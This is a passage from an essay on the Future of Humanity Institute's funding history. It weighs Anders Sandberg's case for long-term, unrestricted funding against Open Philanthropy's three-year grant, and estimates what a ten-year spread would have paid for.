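Sandberg has said he hopes for more organisations like FHI that don't all think alike. In personal reflections quoted in the discussion of his report, he argued that separate groups can criticise one another and that the field can survive if one fails. Open Philanthropy's grant instead concentrated a lot of money and several teams under one Faculty.

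### Longer funding instead of more

Sandberg concludes that long-term funding with fewer restrictions on topic is more valuable than a large amount of funding. Most recipients would say the same, but FHI's history supports him. He quotes an earlier explanation that FHI had to pursue academic grants and do less relevant work because it lacked unrestricted money and guarantees of future funding. The 2018 grant largely solved the lack of unrestricted money, but it lasted only three years.

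If the £9 to £10 million that Open Philanthropy committed had been spread over ten years, it would have added nearly £1 million a year to FHI's budget, almost doubling the 2017 figure. That would have paid for roughly 13 to 19 extra people. If they had four-year contracts, only three to five would have come up for renewal each year, which the Faculty could have handled far more easily. Longer contracts might also have attracted experienced academics. Richard Chappell, the philosopher who criticised the fundraising freeze, pointed out in the discussion of Sandberg's report that people with families and permanent jobs rarely leave those jobs for short-term posts.

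The disadvantage of a longer grant is that FHI would have grown more slowly just as interest in AI was rising, and might never have built teams as large as GovAI. A longer grant would also have needed yearly payments or a clause requiring Oxford to return unspent money. If Oxford had received all the money at the start, it would still have held more than four years' worth when FHI closed in 2024.
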